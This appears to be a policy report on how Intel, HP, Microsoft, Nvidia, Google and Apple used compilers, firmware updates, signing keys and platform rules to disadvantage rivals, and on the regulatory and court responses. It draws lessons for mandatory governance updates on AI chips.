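The engineers also argued more generally that they wrote code for processor models they had tested, so that customers' programs would keep working for years. The dispatcher would not recognise even a future Intel processor if its family number, a code that identifies the design, was anything other than 6, which they said was intentional. Some OSNews readers sided with Intel and added that two chips with the same instruction set can run the same code at very different speeds. They thought Intel could not be expected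 to study a competitor's designs and tune code for them, and that AMD was free to write its own compiler.

Fog (2010) answered that most of the gains need no such tuning. Doing four additions at once is the obvious choice on any processor model with SSE2. The dispatcher could simply have checked which extensions the chip supported. Fog also found only one case in which Intel's code distinguished between two models with the same instruction set.

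He had also tested the engineers' argument about caution by running an old program on Intel's newest processors. The program still chose the fastest code, because Intel had given the new chips family numbers that made them look like models the old dispatcher recognized. Intel could argue that it was able to test its new chips with old programs before selling them. But AMD could have run the same tests, and its chips would not have received the faster code whatever the results.

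Intel's defence is therefore reasonable for fine tuning but weak for whole instruction sets. It also doesn't address the complaint about secrecy. Fog thought few people would have objected if Intel had sold the compiler as a tool for Intel processors only.

### AMD's lawsuit and the 2009 settlement

AMD sued Intel in June 2005, accusing it of designing the compiler "purposely to degrade performance" on AMD machines. AMD also said that the code chosen for its chips could make a program crash. These claims took up five of the complaint's 158 paragraphs. The case was mainly about rebates and threats that allegedly kept computer makers from buying AMD's chips. Intel denied the accusations and blamed AMD's difficulties on AMD itself, for instance on the late arrival of its Athlon 64 processor.

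Two of AMD's other allegations resemble some forms of favouritism that a governance update would allow more closely than the compiler does. AMD said that Intel set up a private group to write a standard for computer memory, and that only Intel and the big memory makers could see the drafts. Joining this inner circle required a unanimous vote, so Intel could keep AMD out and get a head start on designing compatible chips. The group never established its standard.

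The second allegation concerned a rule that would have applied equally to everyone. Intel allegedly proposed to an industry committee that the connectors on laptop memory be rearranged. Both companies would have had to redesign their memory controllers, the circuits that manage the flow of data to and from memory. Intel's controller was on a separate chip, but AMD's was built into the processor, where changes take much longer and cost more. The committee rejected the proposal. AMD was not a neutral witness, but if its account is right, a committee of several companies stopped a skewed technical rule that Intel might have imposed if it had been deciding alone.

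AMD and Intel settled in November 2009. Under their *Settlement Agreement Between Advanced Micro Devices Inc. and Intel Corporation* (2009), Intel paid $1.25 billion and accepted rules of conduct, which ran until 11 November 2019 according to a summary by AMD. The payment covered all of AMD's claims, including two lawsuits in Japan, so it is a poor measure of what the compiler complaint was worth. The agreement expressly excludes any admission of liability.

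One rule in the agreement banned any "Artificial Performance Impairment", meaning a feature that Intel included to harm AMD's products, that made them perform worse, and that was not a consequence of improving an Intel or other product. A failure to act did not count, and the agreement added that Intel had no duty to optimise anything for AMD's chips.

Fog at first thought this obliged Intel to change the dispatcher. A reader of his blog suspected that Intel would describe slower code for AMD chips as merely a failure to optimise. Fog replied that Intel had actively checked the vendor name, though he conceded that the argument about tuning for particular models left a grey area. A chipmaker accused of biasing a governance update could make the same argument by saying that it had tuned a check for Cloud A's network but had not yet done so for Cloud B's.

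### The Federal Trade Commission's order

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer-protection law, filed its own complaint on 16 December 2009. Its *Analysis of Proposed Consent Order to Aid Public Comment* summarises the allegations. Intel had released a new version of its compiler in 2003, shortly before AMD launched Opteron, a strong new processor. Programs made with the new version ran slower on Opteron and other non-Intel chips, and buyers blamed the chips. Several benchmarking organisations then adopted tests made with Intel's compiler, so buyers who compared scores were misled too. The FTC also alleged that Intel had misrepresented the cause of the slowdown to software makers.

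Intel settled this case as well. The Federal Trade Commission's *Decision and Order*, issued on 29 October 2010, states that Intel's agreement was not an admission that it had broken the law or that the alleged facts were true. Fog had been due to testify about the dispatcher, but the settlement made that unnecessary, so Intel's lawyers never had a chance to challenge his evidence in court.

The order's strictest clause, on product design, barred Intel from changing a product in a way that slowed a competitor's unless the change brought "an actual benefit" to Intel's own product. Harm to the competitor did not count as a benefit. Intel had to prove that it had complied and, if it blamed a bug, that the bug was an accident. The clause was tougher than AMD's agreement because the FTC did not have to show any intention to harm. But any real benefit was enough, however small compared with the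 harm, whereas the FTC said that a case under general competition law should weigh the two against each other.

This clause covered processors and graphics chips but not compilers, for which the order mainly required honesty. Intel had to tell customers that its compiler "may or may not optimize to the same degree for non-Intel microprocessors". It also had to name the instruction sets it reserved for its own chips and have evidence for any claim that its compiler was the best. Intel could keep treating other companies' chips worse as long as it said so. Smith (2010) pointed this out at the time in *Intel Settles With the FTC*.

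Intel also had to offer a total of up to $10 million to software makers that had relied on its statements. To qualify, a company had to document what it spent rebuilding its software with another vendor's compiler. Intel could close the scheme after two years or once the money ran out. The FTC originally wanted more, including a free replacement compiler without the bias. It could not fine Intel because it has no power to impose fines for breaches of competition law.

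Another clause would suit the AI chip market well. It let Intel decide how many chips each large customer received during a shortage, but barred it from using those decisions to punish a customer for also buying from a competitor. The order was meant to protect Nvidia, among other companies. The FTC had alleged that Intel misled Nvidia about its product plans, causing Nvidia to waste time designing chips that Intel never intended to let work with its next processors.

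The order expired on 29 October 2020.

### What changed afterwards

Very little changed at first. Smith believed that Intel had stopped favouring its own chips some time before the FTC settlement, though he was still looking for a firm answer. Fog's tests in 2010 suggest otherwise. In June he tried a test version of the next MKL and found that many functions still ran slower code on non-Intel chips. In September he reported that version 12 of the compiler chose code the same way version 11 did, and that the only visible result of the legal battles was a notice on Intel's website.

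Two years later he found what may be the clearest example. Some functions in another Intel library could run only on chips with AVX, so they didn't need a dispatcher to support older chips. Intel included one anyway, with a fast version for its own chips and a slower one for everyone else's.

Fog (2019) found in a second post, *Intel's "cripple AMD" function*, that version 19 of the compiler still withheld the better code from AMD chips. By then most of Intel's libraries contained two dispatchers, a fair one and an unfair one, and he could not work out when each would run. Owners of AMD machines could make MKL use faster code by changing a hidden setting, but the setting stopped working in version 2020.1. Fog suggested that users turn off automatic updates for their mathematics software and stay with the older version. He had heard a rumour that Matlab's makers would do the same.

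The compiler itself changed only when Intel replaced it. In August 2022 Fog reported that Intel's new compiler, based on the open-source compiler Clang, produced code that ran well on other companies' chips. The old notice about unequal optimisation had disappeared. Intel said it had switched because the new compiler worked faster and produced better code. Fog thought the cost of maintaining the old one, competition from better compilers and damage to Intel's image might also have contributed.

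Both settlements had expired by then, so neither could have forced the change. Competition from free compilers seems a more likely cause, though publicity from the legal cases may have helped.

MKL was harder to judge. When asked, Intel would say only that performance on other companies' chips "can vary". The libraries Fog tested used the fair dispatcher when he paired them with the new compiler or another company's compiler, but he had not tested every function. In September 2023 he wrote that it was apparently possible to use Intel's libraries without the bias.

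### How a governance update would differ

Intel's compiler and a governance update are both trusted code that can treat machines differently according to their identity. Intel could do this without a secret key because software makers used its code without inspecting it. Its check relied on a 12-letter name that identified only the manufacturer. A chip that supports attestation can prove exactly which chip it is, so an update could single out one customer's machines. Fog gave the Nano another chip's identity to see what happened, but the owner of a chip with attestation could not run that test.

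The precedent overstates the danger in one respect. Intel's dispatcher hurt people who had bought a competitor's processor, so Intel lost no chip sales by doing so and might even have won some back. But a biased governance update would hurt the chipmaker's own customers. Intel's conduct is therefore stronger evidence that a chipmaker might punish customers who turn to competitors than that it would hurt some of its own customers to help an affiliate.

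Mandatory updates might also get corrections to users sooner. Mathcad was still using a 2004 version of MKL in 2010, so even if Intel had fixed the library straight away, Mathcad's users might have waited years for the fix. If every chip had to install an update within three months, a correction would spread as fast as the bias had.

The biggest difference between the Intel case and a governed chip is how easily the people harmed could work around the problem. A software maker who disliked Intel's compiler could use Microsoft's or a free one, though good substitutes for Intel's libraries were harder to find. Fog published code that replaced the dispatcher, and users could refuse an update that made things worse. The owner of a governed chip could do none of this, because the chip would reject altered firmware and stop working if the owner skipped a mandatory update.

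Disclosure, the FTC's main remedy for the compiler, also relied on customers being able to leave. A software maker who read Intel's notice could switch to another compiler and, for a while, claim back some of the cost. If a chipmaker published a similar notice that its next update might slow some clusters more than others, Cloud B would still have to install the update.

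## What have other holders of signing keys and update channels done to rivals?

Intel's compiler affected only programs that other companies chose to build with it. HP, Microsoft, Nvidia and Google have held something closer to a policy key, because they decide which cartridges, start-up code, workloads or certificates millions of machines will accept. HP has used that power to shut out other makers' ink, while Microsoft has signed the start-up code of a competing operating system for more than a decade.

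### HP's printer updates

HP sells its printers at low margins, as TechSpot points out, so it depends on ink sales. Other companies sell cheaper cartridges that fit the same printers. Each cartridge carries a chip, and on many models the printer's firmware checks the chip and blocks printing unless it is HP's. HP calls this system Dynamic Security and can change the check through a firmware update, so a cartridge may work one day and fail the next. The printer then displays "Non-HP Chip Detected", according to *HP Printer Ink Lawsuit Investigation*.

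HP backed down, at least partly, after the first outcry. Fortune (2016) reported that Jon Flaxman, HP's chief operating officer, admitted the company had not been open enough and promised an optional update to remove the block. But HP kept using Dynamic Security on other models.

Euroconsumers (2022), a European consumer group, lists HP's stated reasons as protecting the quality of the customer's experience, the integrity of the printing system and intellectual property. HP has also presented the ban as a defence against security threats, although RTM World's *HP Escapes Monetary Penalties in Class-Action Settlement* reports that experts played down the danger of anyone hacking a printer through its ink. Even if the danger is real, HP could have offered to test and approve other makers' chips, whereas a complete ban also protects its ink sales.

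Italy's competition authority, AGCM, announced on 9 December 2020 that it had fined HP €10 million. According to the announcement, *HP fined 10 million Euros for misleading and aggressive commercial practices* (2020), HP had not properly told buyers about the cartridge restriction or explained what later updates would do. Owners could easily conclude that a rejected cartridge was faulty, much as some computer buyers had allegedly blamed AMD's processors for the effects of Intel's compiler.

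The authority also found that HP's firmware recorded which cartridges people used, and that HP didn't tell them. HP stored the data in a database and used it to plan its commercial strategy and to refuse help to owners who had tried other makers' cartridges. A chipmaker might likewise make commercial use of the data its customers' machines report, and treat customers who also use rivals' products more harshly.

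The order required HP to change its packaging within 120 days, but not to stop blocking cartridges. A regional court later rejected HP's appeal, according to jim's trade-forum post *HP's Italian Appeal Is Denied*. AGCM reports that when it looked into similar restrictions at Epson and Lexmark, both companies responded with clearer notices. In Italy, a printer maker can apparently block other companies' ink as long as it warns customers.

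American lawsuits have achieved little more. HP paid more than $1.3 million to settle an early class action, according to IT Brew (2024). Customers sued again over a November 2020 update that added the restriction to some printers sold without it, as PC Gamer notes. The two sides settled in August 2024, and a judge approved the terms in March 2025. HP admitted no wrongdoing and paid nothing to most affected owners. Slashdot's *HP Escapes Customer Payouts in Printer-Bricking Lawsuit Settlement* puts the payments at $5,000 to each of three plaintiffs and $725,000 in lawyers' fees. Owners of 21 models can now decline updates that contain Dynamic Security.

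In a suit pending in April 2024, another group of customers alleged that HP had agreed in the first settlement not to bring back Dynamic Security, and that it then brought it back in 2022 and 2023 through automatic updates that nobody could refuse.

None of these cases led to compensation for the companies whose cartridges HP had blocked. Companies that refilled used HP cartridges could stay in business, because the original chip would still pass the check. Companies that made their own chips had to redesign them whenever an update blocked them. Because HP had already sold the printers, it risked losing only its customers' next purchase, as would a chipmaker that changes the rules on chips it has already sold.

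### Microsoft and the start-up code for Linux

Secure Boot on a PC resembles secure boot on an AI chip, but a PC's owner can usually change which keys the machine trusts. Edge (2012), in *LSS*, describes Secure Boot based on a talk by the Linux developer Matthew Garrett. The firmware keeps one list of keys and files that it accepts and another of those it always rejects. Microsoft's key can sign changes to both lists. The PC maker's key ranks above Microsoft's.

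PC makers did not have to install Microsoft's key, but to qualify for the Windows 8 logo and the marketing money that came with it, they had to include the key and turn on Secure Boot. The money mattered because, according to Garrett, the profit on a laptop was "pennies". Linux, the free operating system that competes with Windows, then needed Microsoft's signature to start on a new PC with default settings. It still does on most PCs, according to the Linux Plumbers Conference's *Enabling UEFI Secure Boot Across Modern Build Systems* (2025). The Linux developers could have set up their own signing authority, but Garrett estimated that it would cost millions of dollars at least and take more than a year of work, and nobody volunteered.

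Linux developers wrote a small program called shim, which rarely needs to change. Microsoft signs a copy for each Linux distribution (a packaged version of Linux, such as Debian or Fedora). Shim accepts anything the distribution has signed with its own key, so Microsoft doesn't have to approve every new release.

Microsoft did not charge for signing other developers' boot software. *Microsoft UEFI Certification Authority* (2013), a presentation by Microsoft's Jeremiah Cox to other firmware developers, explained that the $99 fee people complained about went to Symantec for an identity certificate. It also listed what Microsoft would not sign, including hobby projects, unfinished code, anything that let untrusted code run, and software under GPLv3, a common free-software licence. That licence covers GRUB 2, which many distributions use to start Linux. Distributions can sign GRUB 2 themselves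 and load it through shim, a small loader that Microsoft does sign. James Bottomley, who went through the process for the Linux Foundation, called Microsoft's contracts "pretty onerous".

#### The complaints of 2012 and 2013

Microsoft required makers of ordinary PCs to let owners switch Secure Boot off or add their own keys. It forbade both on devices with ARM processors, the kind found in phones and tablets. Williamson (2012), in *Microsoft confirms UEFI fears, locks down ARM devices*, argued that this had nothing to do with security, since Microsoft required the opposite on PCs. Windows ran on about 90 per cent of PCs, where blocking other systems might prompt regulators to act, but on very few mobile devices. If Williamson was right, Microsoft's fear of competition law protected Linux users on PCs before any authority had acted.

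Hispalinux, an association of 8,000 Spanish Linux users and developers, filed a complaint against Microsoft with the European Commission in March 2013. It called Secure Boot an "obstruction mechanism", according to iTnews' *Linux users file EU complaint against Microsoft*. Microsoft replied that Secure Boot was an industry standard for improving security. In January of that year, the Commission had told members of the European Parliament that it had no evidence of a breach, in a joint answer by Almunia (2013), then the competition commissioner. One reason it gave was that PC makers could let users switch Secure Boot off.

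Two years later, with Windows 10, Microsoft stopped requiring PC makers to offer the switch, PCWorld reported. The Commission's reason still technically held, but Linux users now depended on the PC maker's goodwill as well as Microsoft's. Hispalinux's complaint was still pending at the time, according to ID.nl, and the association planned to add the change to its case. The Commission does not appear to have taken any action against Microsoft as a result.

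#### What the signature has cost Linux

Linux has had to give up some features to keep Microsoft's approval. One was kexec, which lets a running system switch to a new kernel without restarting the machine. An attacker could have used signed Linux code and kexec to start a modified copy of Windows, and Microsoft would then have blacklisted that Linux code. Signed versions of Linux therefore had to disable kexec, and Garrett expected that they might have to disable hibernation too.

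Since 2022 Microsoft has also required PC makers to ship Secured-core PCs, a high-security range, with trust in the certificate that Linux relies on switched off. Lenovo's instructions show owners how to turn it back on in the set-up menu. In August 2024 a Windows update stopped Linux from starting on some PCs that had both systems. Microsoft had meant the update to block old, insecure start-up programs and to leave PCs with both systems alone, but its test for detecting those PCs often failed. It withdrew that part of the update in September and announced a fix in May 2025, according to heise online's *Microsoft solves dual-boot problems with Windows and Linux*.

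All three measures had a plausible security reason, but each also made Linux slightly less useful or harder to install, without doing the same to Windows.

#### The expiry of the 2011 certificates

In 2026 Microsoft could have done Linux real harm by being slow. *Microsoft 2011 Secure Boot certificates have expired* (Lukoshko, 2026) gives 27 June as the date the certificate behind shim expired. Code Microsoft had already signed still worked, because the standard requires firmware to ignore expiry dates. But Microsoft could no longer sign new code with the old certificate, and some new PCs trusted only its replacements.

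In *Secure Boot and CA Rollover* (2026), Steve, a Debian developer who also helps review shims, writes that Microsoft created the new keys in 2023 but did not start signing shim with them until October 2025, eight months before the deadline, which he thought was very late. Microsoft had offered Windows users start-up code signed with a new certificate in 2024. Attackers were exploiting flaws in Windows' older start-up code, which made its need more urgent and may explain what looks like a head start for Microsoft's own product. Pratishtha (2025), in *Signing with the new 2023 Microsoft UEFI certificates*, a notice for Microsoft's partners, attributes the slow pace to compatibility faults that Microsoft found in some PCs' firmware.

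Microsoft was helpful once the deadline was close. It promised to sign with the old certificate until the last possible day, and it returned every file in two versions, one signed with each certificate. Debian and other distributions combined the signatures in a single shim that would start on both old and new PCs. Existing Linux machines kept working, and Steve reports in *It's dead, Jim!* (2026) that the review team had accepted 21 shims since May and that Microsoft had signed some within a day.

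The next version of shim will have only the new signature, so PCs without the new certificates may reject it, according to the Debian wiki. Windows' own certificate expired in October. Maldonado (2026) reports in *Los certificados Secure Boot de Windows caducan y la seguridad se resiente* that PCs without the new certificates still start but no longer receive security fixes for the start-up code.

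#### Why Microsoft kept signing

Microsoft shares the job of reviewing Linux's code. Anyone who wants a shim signed first submits it for public review on GitHub, where experienced developers from the Linux distributions check it under a procedure set out in shim-review. Since October 2025, Microsoft has required a yearly security audit from other companies that want its signature, but for shims it normally accepts this review instead. Microsoft can still refuse to sign a shim, but it would be refusing after its competitors' experts had publicly found nothing wrong.

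Microsoft also profits from Linux, because its Azure cloud customers rent many Linux machines. Its good record may therefore be better evidence of its own interests than of how key holders generally behave.

### Nvidia's limits on its own graphics cards

In 2008 Nvidia bought Ageia, the maker of PhysX, which calculates how objects move and collide in games. Some gamers used an AMD graphics card to draw the picture and a cheap Nvidia card to run PhysX. In 2009 Nvidia changed its drivers, the programs that let a computer control its cards, so that PhysX would not run on an Nvidia card while another maker's card was drawing the picture. Customers learned why from a support message published by the website NGOHQ, in which Nvidia cited development costs, quality testing and business reasons.

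The quality argument has some merit, since Nvidia would have had to test its software with drivers it did not control. But Nvidia could have left the feature on without supporting it. Within months a hobbyist released a patch that removed the check, and PhysX ran on the mixed machines. In 2010 Nvidia released a trial driver without the check, then called the omission a bug and said it would fix it.

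PhysX is the clearest case of Nvidia using an update to harm its own customers because they had also bought from a competitor. The stakes were tiny compared with those in AI chips, and no affiliate gained anything. As with Intel's compiler, the motive was presumably to protect chip sales.

The second limit, from 2021, is technically closer to a governance update because it detected a particular kind of computing and slowed it down. Graphics cards were scarce, and people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that paid people for calculations done on their computers. In February Nvidia announced that its new RTX 3060 would detect Ethereum mining and run it at about half speed, saying it wanted the cards to reach gamers. At the same time it launched a separate line of processors for miners, so the limit also steered miners towards a different Nvidia product. In May it extended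 the limit to newly made cards of several other models.

The limiter hurt miners more than it hurt rival chipmakers. AMD stood to gain, and said it would not restrict mining on its own cards. Buyers also knew about the limit before they paid, unlike many of HP's customers.

Nvidia said that the chip, its firmware and the driver checked one another to stop anyone from removing the limit. A few weeks after the launch, it accidentally released a driver for developers that removed the limit. It withdrew the driver, but miners had already copied it. Mining programs then recovered more and more of the lost speed, and in May 2022 the mining company NiceHash announced that its software had recovered all of it. Hackers who broke into Nvidia that February had also demanded that it remove the limit, and they leaked two of the certificates it had used to sign software. Nvidia dropped the limit from its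 drivers in October 2022, a month after Ethereum stopped using mining.

A flexHEG would be harder to defeat. For instance, rollback protection would have kept miners from staying on the faulty driver once Nvidia had issued a corrected one. It would also help enforce a biased rule.

### Chrome and the certificate authorities

A website's certificate ties the site's name to a cryptographic key, and a browser accepts it only if it comes from a certificate authority the browser trusts. Google's Chrome, which roughly two-thirds of web users use, began switching to its own list of trusted authorities in 2022. Google also runs an authority, Google Trust Services, which issues certificates for free. Google therefore decides whether most people's browsers will accept its competitors' certificates.

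Google publishes the conditions for joining and staying on the list. An authority must pass regular audits, follow common industry rules and report its own mistakes publicly. But the policy lets Google add or remove authorities "at its sole discretion", so meeting every condition doesn't guarantee a place.

Google used this power against Entrust, a long-established American certificate authority. On 27 June 2024, it announced on its security blog that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates from November. It cited a pattern of failures over several years, with too little improvement after each. For example, Entrust had issued thousands of certificates with errors and been slow to cancel them. Certificates issued before the cutoff would work until they expired, and websites had more than four months to find another supplier.

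To limit the damage, Entrust arranged to sell certificates from another authority, SSL.com. Companies could also set their own computers to keep trusting Entrust. But Entrust had little of its own to sell once most browsers rejected it, and in January 2025 Sectigo, a competitor, announced that it was buying Entrust's certificate business.

Google's decision looks fair largely because others could check it. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, runs a public database that recorded Entrust's errors. Mozilla sells no certificates, and about a month after Google's announcement it said it would remove Entrust too. Apple also withdrew its trust. Mozilla isn't wholly independent, since most of its income comes from a search deal with Google, but it discussed the evidence in public and gave Entrust a chance to respond.

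There seems to be no public evidence that Chrome has treated Google's own certificate authority more leniently than others. Let's Encrypt, a charity that like Google issues free certificates, and far more of them than most commercial authorities, has stayed on Chrome's list of trusted authorities.

Self-preferencing would be harder to rule out if a rule applied to every certificate authority but burdened some more than others. In 2023 Google proposed cutting the maximum life of a certificate from 398 days to 90. Google's own authority automates everything, so frequent renewal is easier for it than for authorities whose customers install certificates by hand. Shorter lifetimes also improve security, because a stolen certificate is useful for less time. In April 2025 the industry's standards body approved Apple's proposal to cut the maximum to 47 days by 2029. No authority voted against it,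 though some may have hesitated to oppose companies that could remove them.

### How the cases compare

| Case | Did the company publish the rule first? | What could the excluded party do? | Who could overrule the company? |
|---|---|---|---|
| HP's cartridge block | Not adequately, according to AGCM | Reuse HP's chips or redesign their own | Courts and regulators, after years |
| Microsoft's signing of Linux code | Yes | Ask owners to change the PC's settings | The owner, on most PCs |
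| Nvidia's PhysX block | No | Use an unofficial patch | Nobody in practice |
| Nvidia's mining limiter | Yes | Use workarounds or buy AMD's cards | Nobody in practice |
| Chrome's removal of Entrust | Yes, but with full discretion | Resell another authority's certificates | Companies, on their own computers |

Microsoft and Google have the best records. Both published their rules, but so did Nvidia with the mining limiter. Microsoft and Google differed from the others because outsiders examined the same evidence they did, before or soon after each decision. Linux developers review shims and Mozilla reviewed Entrust, whereas nobody outside HP had a say in whether a cartridge was safe.

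Microsoft's power has also been limited because PC owners can delete every key on their machines, including Microsoft's, as Garrett explained on his blog, mjg59. If Microsoft had refused to sign Linux, many users would have switched Secure Boot off, and Windows would have lost some protection too. *How secure boot and trusted boot can be owner-controlled* contrasts PCs with devices whose makers permanently burn a fingerprint of their key into the processor, so that only the maker can supply new firmware. A governed AI chip would have to be more like those devices than like a PC, because an owner who could remove the key could also remove the rules.

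Cloud B would then need someone to overrule the chipmaker quickly. HP's customers waited more than four years between the November 2020 update and the judge's approval of the settlement. A chip that had to accept new rules every three months would have installed about 17 more updates in that time.

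## What have regulators and courts decided about platforms that favour their own services?

European competition authorities have ruled against several technology companies for treating their own services better than competitors'. The closest match to a governance update is a privacy rule Apple imposed on iPhone apps through a system update in 2021. Authorities in France and Italy agreed that Apple was entitled to protect its users' privacy, but fined it because the rule unnecessarily burdened other companies' apps.

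Most European cases rest on Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which prohibits dominant companies from abusing their position. Being dominant is legal, and so is beating competitors with a better or cheaper product, which lawyers call competition on the merits. The European Commission and national authorities can enforce the article, and companies can challenge their decisions in court.

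### Google's price-comparison service

Google runs a search engine and a price comparison service for online shopping. According to SCL's *Google fined 2.4bn euros for preferring its own comparison shopping service* (2024), the European Commission found in June 2017 that Google had given its own comparison results priority over competitors' in 13 European countries. Google put its own results in a box with pictures at or near the top of the page. Competing sites appeared only as ordinary links, which Google's ranking algorithms could push down, and the highest-ranked competitor appeared on average on page four.

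The Commission examined 5.2 terabytes of search results from about 1.7 billion searches. The first result on page two received only about 1 per cent of clicks. After Google began favouring its own service, visits to that service rose 45-fold in Britain and 35-fold in Germany. Some competitors suddenly lost 85 per cent of their traffic from Google in Britain and up to 92 per cent in Germany, and the Commission found no other explanation. An earlier version of Google's service had done badly, and Google admitted in a 2006 document that it didn't work, so quality alone was unlikely to explain the later success.

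Google replied that it had designed the box to help shoppers. It also argued that the Commission was really accusing it of refusing access to its search page, which would have required the Commission to prove that competitors could not do business without that page. The courts disagreed, because Google already let competitors onto the page but gave them worse terms. The General Court upheld the €2.42 billion fine in November 2021, and the Court of Justice dismissed Google's last appeal on 10 September 2024 (Heimann, 2024, *The End of the Google Shopping Saga*).

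Mondaq's *The CJEU confirms Google Shopping* quotes the judges' view that self-preferencing is not, as "a general rule", a departure from fair competition. Three circumstances counted against Google: comparison sites depended heavily on visitors from its search engine, users mostly clicked on the first few results, and the sites had no effective way to replace the visitors they lost. Cloud B would depend at least as heavily on a chipmaker that supplied most of its chips and was the only company able to sign their updates.

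The Commission gave Google 90 days to treat competitors equally but let it choose how. Google began auctioning places in the box, with its own comparison service bidding against the others. Competitors complained that this was not equal treatment, because Google's service paid its own parent company while they paid a rival. The German price-comparison company Idealo continued its lawsuit for damages, according to a company statement published by EuropaWire (2024). In November 2025, a Berlin court ordered Google to pay Idealo about €465 million. The main legal battle lasted fourteen years, according to ADVANT Beiten's *The implications of the Google Shopping judgement*.

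### Android Auto and the security defence

A platform can also hold back a competitor by failing to support its product. The main European ruling on this concerned Android Auto, which shows phone apps on a car's built-in screen. In 2018 the energy company Enel X launched JuicePass, an app for finding and reserving charging stations in Italy, and asked Google to make it work with Android Auto. Google refused, although its own Maps app, which also helps drivers find charging stations, was already available on the car screen. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, later fined Google more than €102 million, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that a dominant undertaking's refusal to ensure that its platform* (2025).

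According to heise online's *European High Court*, Google's reasons were that Android Auto supported only certain kinds of app, such as media and messaging, and that charging apps would have needed a new software template. Google also cited security. These are sensible concerns for software that people use while driving.

Google took the case to Italy's highest administrative court, the Council of State, which asked the Court of Justice to interpret the law. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that such a refusal can be an abuse. Ashurst's *Does the Essential Facilities Doctrine stand after the Android Auto ruling?* explains that a dominant company with an open platform cannot defend itself by showing that the company it refused could survive without access. Android Auto counted as open because Google had designed it for other companies' apps as well as its own.

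A real danger to the platform's security or integrity can justify refusing interoperability with Android Auto, but the lack of a template cannot, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-233/23* (2025). If no template exists, Google would have to provide one "within a reasonable period", as Crofts (2025) reports in *Google must grant Android Auto interoperability despite no 'indispensability,' EU court rules*. It could charge an appropriate fee for the work, according to Clifford Chance's *The Android Auto Judgment of the EU Court of Justice* (2025).

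If Cloud B asked a chipmaker to certify a network card of its own design, the chipmaker might give the same excuse as Google and say that it had no test for cards of that kind. Under this ruling, the excuse would fail unless the card were unsafe or the test technically impossible. But the chipmaker would still have a "reasonable period" to develop the test, and Cloud B might go out of business in that time.

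### Apple's App Tracking Transparency

Each iPhone has an advertising identifier, a code that lets apps from different companies recognise the same device. An advertiser can use it to find out that someone who looked at shoes in one app later bought a pair in another. Apps could read the code unless the user had turned this off in the phone's settings, until iOS 14.5 reversed the default on 26 April 2021. Under the new policy, App Tracking Transparency (ATT), an app can read the code only if the user agrees when shown a prompt that Apple largely wrote. Apple can remove apps from its store if they don't comply.

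Apple's prompt gave users too little information for valid consent under European privacy law, so developers also had to show their own consent screen. Users therefore had to agree twice to receive personalised adverts but could block them by refusing once.

Apple sells adverts too, mainly in its App Store, and chooses which to show using what it knows about its own customers. For these adverts, it shows users a separate prompt once instead of the ATT prompt. Before iOS 15 it did not ask at all, and France's privacy regulator fined it for this.

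#### The French decision

Several advertising and media associations complained to France's competition authority in October 2020, before the rule took effect. In March 2021 the authority declined to suspend the rule but continued investigating, and in 2025 it fined Apple €150 million.

In *Targeted advertising*, the Autorité de la concurrence accepts Apple's aim but calls the way Apple pursued it "neither necessary nor proportionate". The privacy regulator had advised that a few small changes to the prompt would let it collect legally valid consent without reducing user protection, which made the second consent screen hard to defend. The authority thought small publishers suffered most because they relied on data from other companies, while Google and Meta had plenty of their own.

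The authority ordered Apple to publish a summary of the decision on its website for seven days. Apple appealed, and in April 2026 the Paris Court of Appeal refused to exclude the associations from the case but had not yet ruled on the fine, according to *Apple fined €150M over App Tracking Transparency*.

#### The Italian evidence

Italy's competition authority, AGCM, began investigating Apple in May 2023 after a complaint by Meta, and announced a fine of €98.6 million on 22 December 2025. AGCM's *The Italian Competition Authority fines Apple over 98 million euro* (2025) states that Apple should have let developers obtain consent in a single step.

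The full decision, in AGCM's *Bollettino Settimanale* (2025), applies a three-part test. A dominant company's terms are unlawful if they are imposed unilaterally, harm its business partners or others, and are unnecessary or disproportionate for any legitimate aim. The first part was easy to prove because, although Apple had delayed the rule by about seven months, developers said they never had a chance to negotiate its content.

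To show harm, AGCM compared iPhones with Android phones, where developers needed only their own consent screen. Meta could read the advertising identifier of 85 to 90 per cent of its Italian Android users, but only 25 to 30 per cent of its iPhone users. Apple estimated that 45 to 50 per cent of people agreed to its prompt. Il Meteo, a weather app, reported that its yearly revenue per iPhone user halved between 2020 and 2022, while revenue per Android user held steady or rose.

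Some of this evidence is thin. Meta, which had brought the complaint, supplied many of the figures. Il Meteo said that about as few people agreed to its own consent screen as to Apple's, so the second prompt may not explain all its losses. AGCM sent a questionnaire to 1,959 Italian developers, but 465 replied and only 27 of those earned money from advertising. However, AGCM did not need to prove actual losses, because Article 102 requires only that the conduct was capable of causing harm.

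AGCM also found that Apple had probably benefited. Apple's share of the iPhone app installations that came from adverts rose from just over 20 per cent in April 2021 to 60 per cent that September. Its advertising revenue in Italy grew by about 64 per cent in 2021 and again in 2022, then fell by 8.5 per cent in 2023. The growth fits the timing of the rule, but some of it may have come from new advertising space, which Apple added to its store a month after the rule took effect and again in October 2022. The rise in Apple's share of installations may also be overstated, because without the identifier other advertising companies could no longer prove which installations their adverts had caused.

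A second supposed benefit to Apple looks weaker. Apple takes a commission when users pay for an app but usually gets nothing from the adverts inside it. MediaLaws' *Privacy Protection or Abuse of a Dominant Position?* reports that AGCM believed the rule had pushed developers from advertising towards payments. But a four-year study by Reinhold Kesler, cited in PPC Land's *Apple faces four month deadline to redesign ATT prompt in Germany* (2026), compared Apple's store with Google's and found that the rule made an app only 0.071 percentage points more likely to charge an upfront price.

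AGCM classed the case as exploitation of business partners, which does not require proof that Apple favoured itself. Portolano Cavallo's *Italian Competition Authority fines Big Tech* suggests that the exemption for Apple's own adverts may still have been decisive. A cloud provider relying on the same test could complain that a chipmaker's rule was needlessly burdensome without having to prove that the chipmaker meant to help an affiliate.

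#### The German changes

Germany's case ended with changes to the prompts instead of a fine. Its competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, has extra powers over large digital companies that it has formally designated. It opened its inquiry into the privacy rule in June 2022. It designated Apple in April 2023, and Apple lost its appeal in March 2025 (MacRumors, *Apple Loses Appeal Against German Regulatory Controls*, 2025). In its preliminary view, the Bundeskartellamt (2025) objected that the strict requirements applied only to other companies' apps.

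It also examined the wording and layout of the two prompts. The ATT prompt had a warning hand symbol and used the word "tracking", whereas Apple's own prompt used the phrase "personalised advertising". Apple put the option to refuse at the top when other companies wanted data and at the bottom when it wanted data itself. The blogger Nick Heer, whom Tsai (2026) quotes in *App Tracking Transparency Changes in Germany*, thought this difference in button order especially damning.

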